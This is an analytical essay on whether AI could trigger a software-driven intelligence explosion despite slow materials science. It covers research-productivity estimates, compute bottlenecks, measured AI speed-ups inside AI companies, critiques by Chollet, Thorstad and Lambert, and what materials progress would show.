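An intelligence explosion could happen while materials science stays slow if better software alone can drive it. A company can use a better training method almost immediately on chips it already has, whereas a new material takes about ten years to reach commercial use. Nobody yet knows whether software is enough. That depends mainly on how quickly AI research gets harder and whether it needs ever more chips, and the pace of materials research is weak evidence about both.

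### A model of the feedback loop

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider an AI system that does AI research and writes one paper a month. After two papers it has learned to run on half the computing power, so the same chips can run two copies. The next halving is harder to find. If it takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second halving takes only three papers, two copies finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

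The general model uses a number r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means everything that makes AI better apart from the chips, and it has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But once AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the workforce, which halves the time needed. So each doubling takes

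2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

| r | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 times | 2.00 times | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 2 years |
| 1 | 2.00 times | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3 months |

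If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, so the doubling times add up to about nine months, at which point the formula gives infinity. This hyperbolic growth is why r above 1 means an explosion in the model. (The exponent in Ord's equation is a different quantity, equal here to 2 − 1/r, but it passes 1 when r does.) In reality, r would have to fall towards zero as software approached the best that the chips allow.

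Progress can still be very fast when r is below 1. Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement, and at r = 0.8 they take only about two years.

Full automation would also bring a large one-off jump in research effort, because a company could run so many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a day's worth of research. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. Progress would speed up, and r would determine whether it then kept accelerating.

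### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. They divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the human effort behind it. Forethought collected estimates from several fields. All but the last estimate in the table come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computing power needed for training |
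| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of training data needed |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | Efficiency of the programs |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of the solvers |
| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 | Efficiency of the solvers |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Median efficiency on large problems |

The image recognition figure is probably the most relevant to modern AI, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. It comes from dividing a 28% yearly improvement by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

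Forethought raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out many improvements made after initial training and most new abilities. It then cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips. That range is consistent with both a rapid explosion and a clear slowdown.

Later estimates have not settled the question. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort in three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues report that the essay's central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and that the whole 90% range was above 1 only for language models. They calculate that if r stayed near the average of these estimates and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

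Papers are a poor measure of effort, though. Language models use residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on work in computer vision, so counting only papers about language misses some of the research that improved them. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from data on OpenAI's computing power and staff. Each year, software efficiency roughly tripled while a weighted mix of computing power and staff grew about 3.2-fold, which gives an r of about 0.96. This method misses the academic research that OpenAI builds on. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as seems likely, the true r would be higher.

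The model may also fail during an explosion. Economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, not a thousandfold. In the model, an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. The model also treats a smarter AI system as equivalent to a larger number of existing ones. Many mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would, so this assumption could make the estimate of r too low. But intelligence may improve more slowly than efficiency, which would make the estimate too high.

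*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) addresses part of this problem by separating two effects of better software. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. But the paper sets aside the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or training could prevent an explosion.

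### Do AI researchers need more chips?

AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. A researcher with a hundred ideas and enough chips to test one a month is not much better off with a thousand ideas. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the number of experiments they could run might limit progress.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Suppose research effort depends on computing power and labour as follows:

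effort = (computing power)^(2/3) × (labour)^(1/3).

The two-thirds weight on computing power is based on an estimate that OpenAI spent about that share of its research money on it. With this weight, doubling both labour and computing power doubles research effort, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 26%. If the number of chips is fixed, the r that matters is a third of the original estimate, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to about 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

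Labour and chips may be even harder to substitute for each other than this. Economists often use a more general formula:

effort = (½ × (computing power)^ρ + ½ × (labour)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The lower ρ is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. If ρ is −0.2 and both inputs start at 1, effort also starts at 1. If labour then grows without limit while the other input stays at 1, labour's term shrinks to zero and effort approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports that, on this assumption, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Such a limit would end the acceleration, but only after progress had become very fast.

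*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best attempt to measure whether more researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but its two models give opposite answers. Both use the limited data available on leading AI companies. In the main model, researchers and computing power substitute for each other easily, so a software explosion is plausible. The alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and in it more researchers can hardly replace computing power at all.

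Better algorithms would not automatically solve this problem. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten experiments a month, each a tenth the size of its largest training run. A new algorithm then halves the computing power needed to train any given model. The company could now run twenty of the same experiments a month, but it will probably use the saving to train a more capable model. If each experiment must still be a tenth the size of the largest training run, the company can still run only ten a month.

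Small experiments may be enough, though. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Forethought adds that AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them, and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on prompts and tools, which need much less computing power.

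The main evidence against relying on small experiments is that many algorithms work best at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that basic training became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. If companies stopped adding chips, they might soon run out of improvements that worked at their existing scale. But researchers may have found so many large-scale algorithms because they expected more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds.

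Training time would also limit how often AI could build its successor, because the largest runs can last three months or more. Forethought suggests that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective computing power for the new model. Training time would therefore probably delay an explosion more than prevent one, unless each new generation needed most of the gain just to improve.

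Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of existing data won't settle these disputes. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each team improves an algorithm. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well, chips would be less of a bottleneck. Researchers could also test whether algorithms found in small training runs still help in large ones, and vary the algorithm and training data separately to see which matters more. The most informative tests need as much computing power as a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

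A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, along with experiments that use AI labour instead of human labour. Managers' guesses could be badly wrong, but companies could collect them within weeks.

### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

In 2026 AI did much more of the work inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

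These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how much faster they progress. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But if writing code takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double the researcher's pace.

Estimates of the actual speed-up are smaller and less certain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. METR's randomized trials, on the other hand, probably understate the benefit. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

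Cunningham and colleagues use the self-reported figure to test whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people. They estimate that raising the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency and research effort have recently grown at about the same rate (r = 1). A model that scores one point higher therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

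Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Passing the threshold of 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold gain. By this measure, AI was not yet driving its own acceleration, even if the fourfold figure was correct. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is very rough and that the gain per point has been rising, so it could pass 15% soon.

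An intelligence explosion requires each new model to speed up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement. AI can double the pace of research once without starting an explosion, so METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at 1.3 to 3 times its earlier pace doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed that threshold.

The increase could also end quickly. Suppose AI is good at making code run faster but no better at inventing new kinds of model. If the code already uses the chips at 50% of their maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived increases "growth spurts". They also think AI may accelerate in narrow skills such as coding before broader ones. Software might then improve explosively while AI remained poor at much of the practical work of developing a material.

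### Three ways AI could improve AI

Better software is one possible feedback loop. AI could also help make better chips, or earn the money to buy more of them. The three loops depend on materials to very different degrees.

| Loop | What AI would improve | Main delays | Need for new materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Experiments and training runs | None |
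| Better chips | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | Years of development and production | Little for designs, often a lot for processes |
| More chips | Investment in factories, data centres and power | Construction, equipment and permits | Little, but large amounts of existing materials |

Engineers can improve a chip's design without changing its materials, and AI already helps with this, but a new manufacturing process is different. Magee credited materials and processes, which he defined broadly, with about two thirds of the improvement in computing.

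Forethought estimates that r for computing hardware has been about 5 to 7, much higher than for software. If AI systems could immediately use each new generation of chips to design the next, the gains would easily outweigh the rising difficulty of the research. But someone has to build and install the chips first, which might take years even if an AI system designed them in an afternoon.

Making more chips doesn't require new materials, and the world's supply of chips has grown quickly without a matching acceleration in materials science. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Many material properties improve by only a few per cent a year. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which companies use to buy more chips. A shortage of electricity, factory equipment or an existing material could still slow this growth. So could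 local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The loops also reinforce each other. If r for software is 0.8 with fixed chips, software progress alone won't cause an intelligence explosion, but software progress and a growing supply of chips together might. Slow materials research would then matter more, because a lack of better chips could keep the combined loop below the threshold. It matters least if software progress can cause an explosion by itself.

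### Chollet, Thorstad and Lambert

**François Chollet** argues that a self-improving AI would stagnate. In a 2012 essay, he imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random difficulty. Researchers arrive one after another, and each makes the most valuable discoveries they have time for. In his simulations, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points on average, the second's 310 and the third's 246. He then assumed that an AI's discoveries also lose value exponentially. Under that assumption, the AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling, so its speed does too.

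This conclusion follows from the assumption that the pool of discoveries is finite. Almost everyone would accept a ceiling, but the model doesn't show how far away it is. Chollet himself notes that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. Forethought's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumes that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before it reached its limits. That range is a guess, but even the lower figure allows about 20 doublings.

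Chollet also makes a broader argument in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck, and he thinks the roughly linear progress of science shows this. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello replies that civilization's progress has already been exponential. Part of their disagreement may be about how to measure scientific progress, which has no agreed unit. But the bottleneck argument doesn't depend on the measure. It is convincing as long as people do an essential part of AI research. If AI could do all of it, the remaining bottlenecks would be chips, data and time, and we would need measurements to know how much they would slow progress.

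The philosopher David Thorstad wants much stronger evidence before anyone believes in sustained hyperbolic growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can delay the whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop it. Even a modest decline in research productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

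The model above already includes this decline. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more work than the last, but progress still accelerates because the workforce grows by 100%. Computer chips, one of Thorstad's main examples, support his conclusion less well than they seem to. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for transistors corresponds to an r of about 5, despite the enormous increase in research effort. But their estimate for the whole economy corresponds to about 0.3, so whether AI progress accelerates depends a lot on which of these AI research resembles.

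Thorstad mentions mining key materials and building factories among the possible bottlenecks. These could slow the hardware loops, but software running on existing chips could still improve. Thorstad doubts that software has enough room to improve, because people have worked on algorithms for decades. But Forethought expects that training an AI able to do all AI research will take far more computation than a human brain probably performs by adulthood. If so, much more efficient learning should be possible.

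His best argument is that a high growth rate at one time is poor evidence that it will last. He made it in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had cited Alan Turing's invention of the computer as a case where a small advantage in design ability produced a large result. Estimates of r are much better evidence than the example of one inventor, but they have the same weakness, because they mostly describe human researchers with a growing supply of chips. An explosion would need r to stay above 1 for many doublings without human researchers or a growing chip supply.

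**Nathan Lambert**, an AI researcher, thinks AI research is too messy and expensive for a runaway loop of self-improvement. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he writes that companies treat public benchmarks as training goals, so rapidly rising scores don't show that intelligence is rising just as fast. Progress depends on choosing good data, which takes intuition and luck. For example, his team found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved their model's mathematics. He expects each further improvement to cost more, and doubts that companies would give billions of dollars' worth of scarce computing power to AI systems doing research.

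A supporter of the explosion hypothesis replied in the comments that *AI 2027*, the forecast Lambert was criticizing, already allowed for this. It assumed that automating all coding would speed up research only about fivefold, and that people working without AI help would then need about five years to build an AI that could do the rest. The largest accelerations would come only after AI surpassed people at the messy parts of research too. So Lambert's argument is a good reason to expect delays, but it doesn't show that AI can never learn this work, and there is some evidence that it is learning. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

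Lambert also predicted in 2025 that there would be no obvious acceleration. METR's findings at Anthropic now count against that, at least for tasks that are easy to measure. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI has become central to its own development but still expects progress to look "more linear than exponential". He argues that friction grows as companies add agents, because more of the agents' work is repeated or lost. This friction could keep r below 1, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

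### What slow or fast materials research tells us

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance if it is false. Multiplying the original odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio close to 1 hardly changes them.

The table applies this to slow progress in materials. The percentages are invented, and each row starts from a 20% probability that the hypothesis is true, or odds of 1 to 4.

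| Hypothesis | Chance of slow materials progress if true | If false | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software explosion is coming | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | 19% |
| AI and new chip materials are already improving each other explosively | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 5% |

Materials research is nearly as likely to be slow if a software explosion is coming as if it isn't. The loop in which AI improves AI software doesn't use new materials, and we have no reason to expect unusually fast materials research before that loop starts. Even an explosion that had already begun might not show up in new materials on the market for years, because a material that reaches the market today usually began its development about ten years ago, before modern language models existed.

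Slow progress in materials science is strong evidence that an intelligence explosion that depends on rapid improvements in chip materials is not already under way. If it were, new materials should be reaching chip factories unusually quickly. Slow progress is weaker evidence against such an explosion starting later, since AI might get better at materials research first. It also doesn't rule out a rapid increase in the number of chips, which companies can make from existing materials.

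Fast materials research is also weak evidence for an intelligence explosion. With the percentages in the first row, fast progress has a 15% chance if a software explosion is coming and a 10% chance if not. That ratio of 1.5 would raise a 20% probability of a software explosion to 27%. If ordinary causes could easily speed up materials research, the ratio would be even closer to 1.

Materials science could speed up without an intelligence explosion if governments spent more, robots ran more experiments, or chemists got one excellent AI tool that never improved itself. GNoME, for example, used its own results to make better predictions, but people designed the system and it didn't design a better successor. To show that materials were part of an explosion, someone would have to show that AI found a material, that the material made AI chips better, and that the better chips helped AI find the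 next improvement sooner. Faster discovery of useful battery materials or alloys wouldn't show any of this.
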